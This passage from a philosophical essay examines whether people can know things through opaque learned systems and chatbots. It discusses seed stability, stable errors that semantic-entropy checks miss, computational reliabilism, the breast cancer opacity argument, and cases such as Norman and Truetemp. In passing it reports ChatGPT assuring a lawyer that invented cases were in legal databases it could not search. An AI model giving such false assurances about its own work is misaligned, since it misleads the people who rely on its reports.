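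More accurate networks were also more stable. Using a larger network raised accuracy on breast ultrasound from 84.7 to 89.1 per cent, and the share of images on which all the networks agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, where the larger network was no more accurate, stability hardly changed. There were some images that all 50 networks got wrong, and retraining cannot reveal those errors.

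Language models also vary between training runs. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019, five times on each of several tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85 per cent, and two runs were both right on 82 per cent of the questions. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects, average accuracy was 73 per cent, and two runs were both right on 57 per cent. A second run therefore got wrong more than a fifth of the COPA questions that the first got right.

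If the runs' successes on COPA had been independent, two runs would both have been right on about 54 per cent of the questions, only slightly less than the observed 57 per cent. Some of this instability probably comes from runs that trained badly, since accuracy on COPA varied widely between seeds. Measures of agreement also need to account for agreement by chance. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty training runs, does this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

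In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger models trained with different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Predictions of frequent words also converged more reliably than predictions of rare ones. If facts behave like words, a correct answer about an obscure person depends more on the seed than one about a celebrity, which would fit what Jacomy and Borra found about fame.

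### From stability to safety

A system can give the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 answers to each question and separated stable errors, which had the same meaning in every draw, from errors that varied. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many stable errors, or slightly more. Semantic entropy almost inevitably misses stable errors, because it measures disagreement between answers and these answers agree. On science questions, its score for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's errors was 88 per cent when the errors varied and 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, when they were stable.

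Safety is a condition on true beliefs, so a stable falsehood does not show that stable truths are unsafe. This defends stability tests only if the system's stable answers to similar questions are mostly true, as GPT-4's were and Falcon-7B's were not. A user who doesn't already know the truth needs a further check, and the best one is to add a different model to the test. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. Two models can still share a mistake that is common in their training text.

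The variations tested may also not be the close ones, meaning those that could easily occur. Hardly anyone types a mathematics problem backwards, so failing on one is weak evidence that the ordinary answer was lucky. An experiment may also leave out a close variation, such as an X-ray from another hospital. Counting errors doesn't solve this, because a case's probability doesn't determine how close it is.

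One reply is to take the variations from real use, for example by collecting the ways people ask a question. A better one is to use failures to find out how the system works. Moving the markers on chest X-rays was informative because it showed that the Covid models relied on them, even if nobody would move a marker in practice. Once researchers know which feature matters, they can ask whether it could easily have misled the system where people use it. They must still judge how close that possibility is, but they can investigate the hospitals and markers involved.

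Finally, an answer may be stable because the model memorised it. A model that has seen a competition problem with its solution might recognise the problem in any wording and repeat the answer. But a memorised answer isn't always correct by luck. People know most dates because they remember them, and an answer remembered from an accurate source can be safe. Memorisation is a problem mainly when someone takes a correct answer as evidence that the model can solve similar problems.

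Changing the numbers in a problem helps to distinguish recalling the answer from working it out. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses pairs of variants, a paraphrase that should keep the answer the same and an edit of the numbers that should change it. A model that only remembers the original answer will answer the paraphrase correctly and the edited version incorrectly. A model that answers both correctly can solve problems of that type, but it may still have recalled the answer to the original one, just as a student who could derive a formula may remember it instead.

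## Opacity and what a user can know

People who act on a learned system's answer have seldom tested whether that answer is stable. A doctor may know only that the hospital's program did well in trials. Even if its prediction is right and could not easily have been wrong, the doctor does not know how the program reached it, and philosophers disagree about whether a belief formed this way is knowledge or luck.

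### Justification from outside the algorithm

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek set out computational reliabilism in 2018 as a theory about computer simulations. As Schmidt and Blatt recount in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (2026), it holds that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable computational process. Durán and Formanek also expected people to give reasons for thinking a process reliable. They listed four sources of such reasons, none of which requires following the whole calculation: verification and validation methods, tests of robustness, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

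In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to learned systems and holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. The system includes the practices of the people who build, maintain and use the program, and it is reliable if it would give true outputs most of the time over an appropriate range of cases. The rival view, based on transparency, is that a person is justified in believing an output when someone has shown how the algorithm arrived at it and the person has reason to accept that account. For example, LIME, which approximates a classifier's behaviour around a single case with a simpler model, might show that a diagnosis of flu depended on the patient's sneezing and headache, and that the absence of fatigue counted against it.

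Durán's main example against transparency is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, including about 1,120 of people without convictions. Given one photograph from each group, the network gave the higher score to the right one about 95 per cent of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of pictures. A full account of the calculation would list the facial distances and curves that led to the label "criminal", but it would give nobody a reason to believe that the person in the photograph was a criminal. Durán calls it circular to justify an output by the same functions that computed it.

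This objection is convincing for learned systems, though it would not apply to every calculation. Each step of a mathematical proof preserves truth, so following the steps justifies the theorem. Following a trained network's steps shows only that its arithmetic is correct, and correct arithmetic on facial measurements may have nothing to do with crime. Transparency can still take justification away. DeGrave and colleagues examined which parts of X-rays influenced Covid-19 models and found that the models were using markers on the images. A user who relies on performance alone cannot discover this way that an accurate system is right for the wrong reasons.

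### What makes a system count as reliable

Durán proposes three types of "reliability indicators" in place of transparency. His analogy is the microscope, which people trust because its makers applied the laws of optics, trained observers use it, and a scientific community can judge what those observers report.

Technical performance covers how developers specify, code, test and maintain a system. For example, developers of a program that predicts the course of a disease can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients with the same form of the disease. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had poor technical performance. Its makers tested the software inadequately, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent the overdoses that followed.

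What Durán calls computer-based scientific practice concerns how well a system incorporates scientific knowledge. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for possible drugs, suggested during the pandemic that baricitinib, an arthritis drug, could treat Covid-19. It uses a graph of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs, which connected baricitinib to proteins that help the virus enter cells. Wu and Zhang's network used no theory of crime at all. Expert knowledge also belongs here, and it can make a system reliable in one place only. IBM's Watson for Oncology reportedly did well in the United States, but only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark matched what local doctors judged best. (Agreement with local doctors is an imperfect measure of truth, since they may be the ones who are wrong.)

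The third type, the social construction of reliability, consists of the debates in which a community accepts or rejects a system's outputs. After BenevolentAI suggested baricitinib, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's antiviral defences and expose some patients to infections such as shingles. The team behind the proposal largely accepted the warning for patients with weak immune systems, and further laboratory tests supported the drug's use. Durán holds that justification requires this kind of scrutiny as well as good technical performance and sound science.

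Durán leaves open how to weigh indicators that conflict. It is also unclear whether the indicators make a system reliable or are only evidence that it is. Suppose an amateur trains an excellent classifier, tells nobody how, and never tests it. Goldman's theory would count its outputs as justified, because only the process's tendency to produce true outputs matters. Durán's definition seems to exclude them, since it requires a reliable system to have been developed in accordance with the indicators. This requirement makes his theory more useful to someone deciding what to trust, but it also makes justification depend partly on developers' good conduct and not only on a connection with truth.

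### Rare but egregious errors

Paul Humphreys, who defined epistemic opacity, later argued that reliabilism is the wrong theory for neural networks. In a 2020 lecture he pointed to what he called statistically insignificant but serious errors. These are too rare to change a system's truth ratio, but so bad that the system can no longer provide a basis for knowledge. Durán illustrates them with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance software included code from Ariane 4 that had worked in every earlier use and test. About 37 seconds after launch, the software tried to store a measure of the rocket's horizontal velocity in a 16-bit format, which can hold no number above 32,767. The number was too large, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. One failure among all those runs barely affects the code's truth ratio.

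The severity of an error can affect knowledge, and not only decisions about what to do, because a gross error can be better evidence about a process than a near miss is, even though each adds just one false belief. Most readers will go on trusting a historian's other dates if she dates one battle a year too late, but they will start to doubt the rest of her book if she says that Napoleon fought in the Crimean War. Humphreys's objection is strongest when read this way, because a single absurd output may then show that the system was never doing what users had inferred from its success rate.

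Durán replies by separating random errors from systematic ones. A random error, such as a one-off arithmetic fault, is "epistemic bad luck": a reliable process happens to yield a falsehood. To tell the two kinds apart, he proposes running the system again under similar conditions. If a random fault spoils one run in 10,000, it will spoil both of two independent runs only once in 100 million, so an error that recurs is very probably systematic. The test is less informative about language models, because they sample their answers. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, a second run has a 70 per cent chance of not repeating it, even though the tendency to err is part of the model.

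Durán traces systematic errors to faults in the indicators and proposes a remedy for each.

| Fault in the indicator | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It holds only under certain conditions | A face recogniser that works on uncovered faces meets people in surgical masks | Suspend trust until the old conditions return or developers adapt the system |
| It is the wrong indicator | Wu and Zhang took predictive accuracy as a sign that their network detected criminality | Adopt a better indicator and revise the assessment accordingly |
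| An indicator is missing | NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name | Let the relevant community examine the output and, if necessary, overrule the earlier assessment |

These rules are sensible once someone has discovered an error, but they do little to help the doctor who relied on NarxCare the week before. They also risk making reliability too easy to defend, because after any failure someone could describe the system as reliable for everyone except patients of that kind. This is the generality problem again. Durán's better point is that withdrawing trust after a single serious error demands certainty, which no source of belief could provide.

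Durán also sees no problem for reliability when a faulty computation happens to give a true output, because a true output is not an error. The program that reported the right year because of a smudge would not concern him. Computational reliabilism therefore gives an account of justification, but it needs a further condition to exclude veritic luck.

### The person who reads the output

Schmidt and Blatt object that the computational process is only part of what produces a belief, because someone has to read and interpret the output. Suppose a robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that it is certainly a door, while a developer who knows how the system fails will be more cautious. The same output then contributes to an unreliable process in the novice and a reliable one in the developer.

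The system described earlier, whose errors cluster in a tenth of its cases, shows how large the difference can be. A user who accepts every output forms true beliefs 95 per cent of the time, while one who recognises the harder cases and forms no belief about them is right 98 per cent of the time. Users can also misread an accurate output. Durán mentions a model that put pneumonia patients with asthma at low risk. This was statistically accurate given the care that such patients received, but doctors tend to assume that such predictions compare patients who receive the same care. A doctor who took the low score to mean that an asthmatic patient needed less care would have been wrong.

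Schmidt and Blatt also argue that a process needs a higher truth ratio to count as reliable when more is at stake. They draw on a well-known pair of cases in which a man recalls that his bank opens on Saturdays and decides to come back then. If missing the deposit would cost him a small fine, he seems to know that the bank will be open. If it would be disastrous, he seems not to know until he checks. If the threshold for some decision were 97 per cent, the careful user above would be justified and the other would not. Many philosophers deny that knowledge depends on the stakes in this way. They can say that the man knows in both cases, and that high stakes only make it unwise to act without checking. On either view he should check when the stakes are high, so the disagreement matters more for the definition of knowledge than for practice.

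Most users can't judge any of this. Schmidt and Blatt discuss a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. An officer has to understand that the map covers only radiation from solid objects, and that gamma rays can hide alpha and beta rays. Schmidt and Blatt recommend that independent certifiers assess both the machine and its operators' training. Certifiers would need a description of the system's main components, design choices and foreseeable problems, so the system would be partly transparent, but only to specialists.

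Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, accept reliabilism as a theory of knowledge but deny that it can justify every use of a learned system. They compare a trained classifier with an expert birdwatcher, who can't fully explain how he recognises a rare flycatcher but is justified in his belief because the process is reliable. They conclude that demanding an explanation may be misplaced if the aim is knowledge. Reliability still has to be monitored, because a process can stop being reliable when its surroundings change. Dragonflies, for example, find water by the way it polarises light, but oil polarises light more strongly, so they land in pools of oil and get stuck.

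Smart and colleagues' examples of insufficient justification are scores that estimate whether a prisoner will be arrested again or a borrower will default. Someone harmed by a decision based on such a score should be able to contest the decision, and a person should be answerable for it. Accuracy doesn't ensure either, so they want human procedures around the model's outputs. Their complaint that nobody can give a model new or mitigating information fits a fixed risk score better than a language model, whose prompt can include it, but changing an output this way doesn't make anyone accountable. These objections leave open whether a user can know that an output is true, since a judge might know that a prisoner's risk is high and still owe that prisoner a hearing.

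### The breast cancer case

A more pessimistic argument about knowledge itself comes from Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*. (This is Eva Schmidt; Blatt's co-author is Michael Schmidt.) They describe a doctor who relies on an opaque system to predict a patient's risk that breast cancer will return. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable. Their argument has the following steps:

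1. The system is opaque.
2. Systems of this kind can malfunction.
3. The doctor cannot check whether the prediction is correct.
4. The stakes are high.
5. In these circumstances, if the doctor's belief is true, it is true by luck.
6. Knowledge is incompatible with luck.
7. So the doctor does not know.

To support the fifth step, Schmidt and colleagues introduce a version of the safety condition called Safety\*. Standard safety depends on how easily the belief could in fact have been false. If the system is working and could not easily have failed, the doctor's belief is safe in this sense even if the doctor can't tell. Safety\* depends instead on how easily the belief could be false from the doctor's own perspective. They argue that, from this perspective, the belief could easily be false despite the evidence of reliability. If Safety\* is necessary for knowledge, the doctor doesn't know.

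The condition needs a limit on which errors count as close from a person's perspective. If a malfunction were close merely because it would look the same to the doctor as normal operation, then being a brain in a vat would be close for everyone, and people would know almost nothing about the world. The probability of error does not obviously help either, since the doctor's evidence is that errors are rare. The doctor is better off in this respect than Norman, Laurence BonJour's reliable clairvoyant, who has no evidence for or against his power.

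The doctor may instead resemble the lottery ticket holder who has only the odds. But the ticket holder lacks knowledge even when the prize is small, so if the comparison holds, the fourth premise is unnecessary. If the stakes do matter, as in the bank example, a student who used the same prediction in a classroom exercise could have knowledge that the doctor lacks, so opacity alone would not prevent knowledge.

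It is also unclear whether knowledge excludes this kind of luck. Pritchard distinguishes veritic luck from reflective luck, which is luck relative to what a person can tell by reflection alone. Safety\* seems meant to rule out something close to reflective luck. An internalist has good reason to exclude it, but an externalist can accept that the doctor is lucky in this sense and deny that it matters, just as people can know things by sight without knowing how their eyes work.

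The third premise is less closely connected with opacity than it first appears. Doctors have long used the Nottingham Prognostic Index, a formula for breast cancer that multiplies the tumour's size in centimetres by 0.2 and adds two scores from 1 to 3, one for the tumour's grade and one for its spread to lymph nodes. A two-centimetre tumour of grade 2 that has not reached the nodes scores 0.4 + 2 + 1 = 3.4. Being able to check this sum does not let anyone check in advance whether the patient's cancer will return. A doctor who believes that it will not return is relying on the odds, whether the prediction comes from a network or a formula. A doctor who believes only that the risk is low can be right even if the cancer returns. Knowing that the risk is low requires evidence that relevantly similar patients seldom relapse, which tests of an opaque system can provide.

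Transparency can still help users check individual recommendations. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, agree that researchers can test a system's accuracy and fairness without understanding it. They describe a doctor who learns that a model recommended a different treatment partly because of the patient's ethnicity, investigates, and discovers a genetic risk she had overlooked. In another version, the model has made a rare mistake about the link between ethnicity and that risk, and she notices. With an opaque model, she could only defer to the recommendation or refuse it. But Lim and colleagues count an explanation as transparent only if it closely matches how the model works, and they allow that such an explanation may be impossible for the most useful models.

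### Thermometers, drugs and expert testimony

If the breast cancer argument worked as it stands, it would also apply to instruments that plainly give people knowledge. Suppose a nurse on an intensive care ward takes a patient's temperature with a digital thermometer. The nurse doesn't know how the sensor works, thermometers sometimes fail, the patient may be in danger, and on a busy night there may be no second thermometer available. Yet almost everyone would say that if the thermometer is working, the nurse who reads it knows the patient's temperature.

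One difference is that thermometers often fail in obvious ways, with a blank screen or an absurd number, while a faulty predictor usually gives a number that looks like any other. Another is that engineers understand the thermometer even if the nurse does not. But some thermometers drift and read half a degree too low with no outward sign, and a nurse with a sound one still seems to know the patient's temperature. Presumably the nurse can know this because the maker tested the design and somebody at the hospital recalibrates the instruments. If so, whether a doctor can learn from an opaque predictor depends largely on whether somebody looks for its hidden failures and corrects them.

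Testing can show that a medicine works before anyone can explain how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they surely knew that it did. The comparison supports computational reliabilism, but it has limits. Knowing that a drug usually helps is knowledge about patients in general, and a doctor can see whether it has helped a particular patient. A prediction of cancer risk is about one patient, and it may take years to find out whether it was accurate. A drug also stays the same over time, whereas developers may update a predictor after the trials that established its reliability.

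The argument causes even more trouble for expert testimony. A patient who asks an oncologist about the risk of relapse can't fully follow the oncologist's reasoning or check the answer. Oncologists make mistakes, and the stakes are as high as they were for the doctor. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, points out that human minds are often opaque to one another in Humphreys's sense, and that people can be opaque even to themselves. If these conditions together ruled out knowledge, patients could hardly ever learn a serious diagnosis from their doctors.

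A defender of the argument could reply that the patient can question the oncologist and hold her responsible. That difference is real, but it bears more directly on what Smart and colleagues call moral justification. Many patients ask no questions and still learn their diagnosis. Being open to questions may make experts more careful and so more reliable, but testing and monitoring can also make a predictor more reliable. The four premises about the doctor are therefore probably not enough to rule out knowledge. The argument is more persuasive with the added premise that nobody can notice the system's failures, but it then applies to poorly monitored systems and not to opaque ones as such.

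### Judging a chatbot as a source

A chatbot's user usually has less evidence of its reliability than the doctor, who at least has trial results for a single task. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) asks when someone should believe a chatbot's output without confirming it elsewhere. He accepts some risk of error. For example, he believes a retailer's website when it lists a product as out of stock, although the site could be mistaken. He doubts that an overall reliability figure would help with chatbots, because their accuracy varies with the topic, wording and version, and because companies keep changing them. He therefore examines five ways people ordinarily judge a source and argues that chatbots undermine each one.

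People trust some sources for their authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't have this authority, because it is indifferent to truth and represents only how people talk. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited non-existent cases from ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were in legal databases, although it couldn't search them. Magnus acknowledges that a network trained on Othello moves came to represent the board, but he notes that its training text contained only moves, whereas a chatbot also learns from chatter about the game and from discussions of Shakespeare's play.

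However, indifference to truth can't be the decisive problem, because a thermometer and the retailer's website are also indifferent to truth. Tests of how well an instrument performs can justify trusting it. The lawyer's mistake was to accept the chatbot's assurance about itself without evidence that such assurances were reliable.

Magnus is more convincing about style. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn the language and the subject together. Training on text breaks that connection, so a chatbot's false answers are as likely to sound expert as its true ones. A user who believes an answer because it sounds expert could easily have believed a false one for the same reason.

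Plausibility is useful mainly for rejecting a chatbot's answers. When Magnus asked about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, ChatGPT attributed it to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which the thesis's name alone shows to be wrong. He thinks plausibility can't support accepting an answer, because chatbots don't distinguish conjecture from assertion. Whether they do now seems to depend on the model. In tests by Şenol and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku usually abstained or hedged on questions beyond its knowledge, while GPT-5.4-mini usually stated a falsehood outright. The lack of a hedge is therefore some evidence that an answer from Claude 4.5 Haiku is correct, but very little evidence for one from GPT-5.4-mini.

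Magnus uses "calibration" to mean testing a source on what one already knows and then trusting it on what one doesn't. In his example, ChatGPT gave good answers about inductive risk, which is closely related to the thesis, but terrible ones about the thesis itself. Only a handful of papers use that name for the thesis, so the failure fits the general finding that models do worse on obscure facts. The example worked with ChatGPT 3.5 throughout 2023, but it is weak evidence about how often newer models fail in this way. A user still has to guess which questions are similar enough that a good answer to one is a reason to trust the answer to another.

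The last method is to sample several answers from one model or consult several sources. Experiments contradict Magnus's claim that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, leaves a user little better off than asking once. When Kalai and colleagues had a model abstain if its two answers disagreed, the remaining answers were more reliable. Tan and colleagues found that a second model seldom shared the first one's stable errors. Models can share a mistake, so agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but it gives users evidence they can't get from a single fluent answer.

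Magnus concedes that there may be methods other than these five. One is to rely on somebody else's assessment, as people do with thermometers. Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, argues that a person's degree of confidence in a system is justified if and only if it comes from a method of assessment that usually yields confidence matching systems' actual trustworthiness. Users can't run thousands of tests before each decision, so Ferrario expects them to rely on certificates from auditors and regulators. For a chatbot, a certificate would have to cover particular subjects and uses, since an average over all questions would reveal little about any one of them. It would also have to be recent, since Ferrario treats trustworthiness as something that can change.

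## Whether justification requires reasons

A certificate gives a chatbot's user a reason to believe its answers, but process reliabilism doesn't require users to have such a reason. On that theory, a belief can be justified even if the believer doesn't know what process produced it or whether the process is reliable. Some of the best-known objections to reliabilism are stories about people in this position.

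### Norman and Truetemp

In BonJour's 1980 story, Norman's clairvoyant hunches are always right, but he has never checked them and has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power. One day he has a hunch that the American president is in New York, and he believes it. BonJour argues that the belief is unjustified whether or not Norman thinks he is clairvoyant. If he does, he is relying on an irrational belief, because he has no reason to suppose that anyone has such a power. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he should dismiss the thought as a baseless hunch.

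Keith Lehrer described a similar case in 1990. Truetemp has routine brain surgery, and the surgeon secretly implants a "Tempucomp", a very accurate thermometer connected to a device that produces thoughts about the temperature. Later, Truetemp finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and he believes it without looking at a thermometer. Beddor points out that most people can't tell the temperature so precisely, and that Truetemp has no reason to think he can.

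Neither man is right by veritic luck. The hunch and the implant would have produced true beliefs in nearby cases too, so both beliefs are safe. But neither man has any reason to think his belief is true. If that is enough to deprive them of knowledge, a justification has to do more than exclude veritic luck.

### When the device is a learned system

Truetemp's case is the same whether his implant follows a formula or contains a neural network trained on weather data. Who has evidence that the device works matters more. Even if the surgeon has tested it for years, Truetemp's belief seems no better justified if she tells him nothing. A developer's test results therefore don't answer BonJour's objection by themselves. Computational reliabilism, which counts such tests as indicators of reliability, answers it only if the person relying on the system has some idea that the indicators exist.

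A user who knows a system's track record is in a much better position. If Truetemp compared his thoughts with a thermometer for a month and found no errors, he would have an ordinary inductive reason to trust the next one. Most people who consult a learned system know that a machine produced the answer, and they usually know something about how such machines perform. Schmidt and Blatt hold that a responsible assessment of reliability needs a justification internal to the person making it, although they expect institutions to divide up much of the work. A doctor can rely on trials that other people ran, but needs some reason to think the trials support the prediction. Someone who believes the first answer from an unfamiliar app has little reason to trust it, and so is closer to Norman's position.

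The system itself might also store its track record. A forecasting program, for example, could save its past forecasts with the outcomes and abstain on the kinds of question it has often got wrong. It would then have something that works like evidence of its own reliability, which Norman never had. Training alone doesn't provide this, because it adjusts the parameters in response to errors but leaves no list of those errors for the finished network to use.

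### Replies from externalists

Some reliabilists restrict the processes that can justify a belief. Jack Lyons requires any belief that isn't inferred from others to come from a "primal system", whose workings can't be introspected and which developed through learning and innate constraints. This rules out the Tempucomp but not eyesight. Lyons supports the restriction with the case of Nyrmoon, an alien whose species evolved clairvoyance and whose hunch about his president seems justified. Beddor replies with the case of Nyrmoon's cousin Noramoon, who was born without the faculty but acquired an even better one an hour after birth, when she was exposed to radioactive waste. Her hunches seem to Beddor as well justified as Nyrmoon's.

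A trained network fits Lyons's definition better than the Tempucomp does, if its architecture counts as innate constraints. But it would be strange if an implant that had learned to track the temperature could justify Truetemp's belief while an equally accurate programmed implant could not.

Alvin Goldman proposed in 1986 that a process must be reliable in "normal worlds", meaning situations that fit people's general beliefs about the world. This rules out Norman's belief, because most people think clairvoyance doesn't work, but people have no general beliefs about Tempucomps. In 1992 he suggested instead that people judge a belief by comparing its source with mental lists of processes they approve and disapprove of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norman's clairvoyance would resemble disapproved processes such as extrasensory perception. This may well explain why his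 belief strikes people as unjustified, but it doesn't show that they are right. Someone who knew about chatbots only from the story of the lawyers' invented cases might disapprove of all of them, including reliable ones.

A more promising reply is that Norman has evidence that he isn't clairvoyant. Goldman argued that Norman should reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would already have noticed himself forming inexplicable beliefs that turned out to be true. Truetemp likewise has excellent evidence that he is an ordinary person with no thermometer in his head. Beddor tests this reply with Baby Norman, a clairvoyant infant who hasn't lived long enough to acquire such evidence. When Baby Norman senses that his father is in the kitchen, his belief doesn't seem irrational.

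Reliabilists then have to explain, without appealing to justification itself, when evidence defeats a belief. Under Goldman's 1979 test, a belief is defeated if the person could also have used another reliable process that would have led them not to hold it. Suppose Dina sees a red sculpture in a museum, and Steph, who works there, tells her it is white but lit by red lights. Dina could have believed Steph, who is generally reliable, and she would then have stopped believing that the sculpture is red. By Goldman's test, she is no longer justified in believing it is red, even if Steph is mistaken.

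The test gives the wrong result if Cora, the curator, then tells Dina that Steph is thinking of a different exhibit. Dina seems justified again, even though she could still have believed Steph. The test also rules out too many beliefs. Beddor imagines Harry, who can accurately predict what the sceptical philosopher Peter Unger would once have advised in any situation, and who would follow that advice. If Harry had used this ability, he would have stopped believing that there was a tree in front of him. But the fact that he could have used it gives him no reason to doubt that the tree is there. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) also rejects several reliabilist replies, and uses the proper function of cognitive processes to explain why such beliefs are defeated.

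An externalist can also accept that Norman's belief is justified. Timothy Williamson says that the victims of a deceiving demon have unjustified but blameless beliefs. Norman's belief could be the reverse, blameworthy because he trusted a hunch but justified because the hunch came from a reliable faculty. This keeps the theory simple, but it means a person can be justified in holding a belief they ought to have given up. This response is much easier to accept for Baby Norman than for the adult.

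Most users of language models have heard that chatbots invent things, so they are in the adult's position. Even if reliabilism is true, they need some evidence that a model is reliable on the kind of question they are asking, to outweigh what they have heard.

### Knowledge as a standing in the space of reasons

Some philosophers think that knowledge depends on reasons rather than on how a belief came about. Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1956 that to call a state knowledge is to place it in the "logical space of reasons", in which people justify what they say. Robert Brandom developed this idea into a theory of meaning. On his view, asserting something commits the speaker to it, and listeners keep track of what follows from it and whether the speaker is entitled to it. A parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things may be as reliable as a human observer, but only the human takes on commitments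 by saying "red", such as that the thing is coloured.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, uses this theory to argue that language models neither understand nor assert anything. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A claim gets its meaning from its role in inference, which people sustain by treating one another as committed and entitled.
2. Understanding a claim therefore requires following norms of inference, and not merely behaving in accordance with them.
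3. What a model acquires in training is statistical patterns in how words occur together.
4. Conforming to a statistical pattern, however closely, is not following a norm.
5. So language models do not understand claims, and cannot assert them.

The fourth premise draws on Brandom's criticism of "regularism", the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly. A regularity describes what someone does, while a rule also determines what would be a mistake. Developers correct models using human ratings of their answers, but Sambrotta thinks this differs from correcting a child. Adults treat the child as answerable for what it said, whereas the ratings only adjust the model's statistics. On this view, a chatbot that gives reasons and withdraws a claim when challenged is only simulating assertion.

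The third premise describes what training rewards, but a network may learn more than that. The network trained to predict Othello moves, for example, came to represent the board. Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue more generally that the slogan "LLMs can only predict next-tokens" implies no fundamental limit on cognition. The fourth premise is more plausible, but it also applies to people, because a complete physical description of a human brain would contain only regularities too. If people follow norms because they belong to a practice in which others hold them to account, the question is whether a model could also belong to such a practice.

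A functional reply is that it could, if it did what participants do: draw the consequences of its claims, notice what conflicts with them, defend them when challenged and withdraw those it couldn't defend. How it did this would not matter. Marchettoni (2025) argues along these lines that being able to give and ask for reasons is enough to place a system in the space of reasons, and that the complexity of deep neural networks is no obstacle. Part of this ability can be tested. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) bases a measure of "epistemic stability" on the obligations an assertion creates. For example, anyone who asserts that Paris is the capital of France cannot coherently deny that France is a sovereign country.

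Sambrotta could answer that a model might pass every such test and still be simulating. The remaining disagreement is about responsibility. Leighton (2025) holds that language models are sensitive to norms but not responsible to them, so they take part in linguistic practices without being responsible speakers. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and ties commitment to conscious agency. It opposes Reto Gubelmann's view that training on human feedback already involves models in norm-governed practices. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), models produce candidate moves in the game, and people decide what standing those moves have.

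Even if models have no standing, their users may still gain knowledge from them. Sparrow and Flenady argue in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where people accept responsibility for them. That may be true of taking a machine's word for something, but people also learn from things that nobody vouches for. A bird's alarm call can justify the belief that a hawk is near. Similarly, a user can infer that a model is probably right about a question because it has usually been right about similar ones, and the user can answer for that inference. However, the wording of a model's answer may suggest stronger grounds than there are, a problem that *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes as assertion that exceeds the speaker's entitlements.

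Being able to give reasons for a belief also doesn't exclude luck. Gettier's Smith could have defended his belief about the ten coins against any challenge his colleagues were likely to raise and still have been right by accident.

### Hila's internalist argument

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Angjelin Hila also denies that chatbots have the best kind of knowledge, but argues from internalism. Hila maintains that chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist standards but still fail internalist ones. By Hila's standard, a belief is knowledge only if the believer has reasons that could serve as premises for it. Someone who follows the proof that transfinite numbers exist meets this standard, while someone who accepts the result on mathematicians' authority merely relies on a good source. Hila argues that chatbots fall short because they have no access to ground truth,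 have no reflective access to the reasons for their answers, and only transmit what people have already justified.

The first part of the claim about ground truth is that people control the data a model learns from. But this is also true of students, who, as Hila observes, get most of their abstract knowledge from textbooks and classrooms. It is less true of a system that learns by running programs, since whether a program works doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it. The second part is that models cannot evaluate evidence. Hila cites hallucination as a sign of these shortcomings, but hallucination is a failure of reliability. A thermometer may never be wrong even though it can't reflect on reasons, and people who can reflect on theirs still misremember.

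"Reflective access" could mean several things. If it means being able to state good reasons for an answer, chatbots often have it. If it means being able to report what actually produced the answer, we need experiments to find out whether they can. If it means conscious awareness, the claim depends on whether machines can be conscious. Hila says that the capacity can't be engineered because it "eludes mathematical formalization", but this is weak support, because networks learn to recognise dogs even though nobody has a formal definition of what a dog looks like.

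The claim about transmission is the least convincing. A model passes on what others have established when it summarises an encyclopedia article, but not when it proves a new theorem. Hila accepts that models can detect new patterns, but says these count as knowledge only when people can explain them. This makes human understanding part of the definition of knowledge, so the claim that models lack knowledge of their own follows from the definition rather than from a discovery about models.

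Hila's standard is less demanding for users than it seems. People can't examine the grounds for everything they believe. A commuter crossing a bridge, for example, has to rely on engineers. Hila asks such people to evaluate the reliability of their sources, which a user can do by checking a model's record on a subject. Hila's larger worry is that if everyone did only this, fewer people would understand the grounds of their beliefs. That would be a serious loss, but it wouldn't make any particular user's belief true by luck.

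### Believing for a reason

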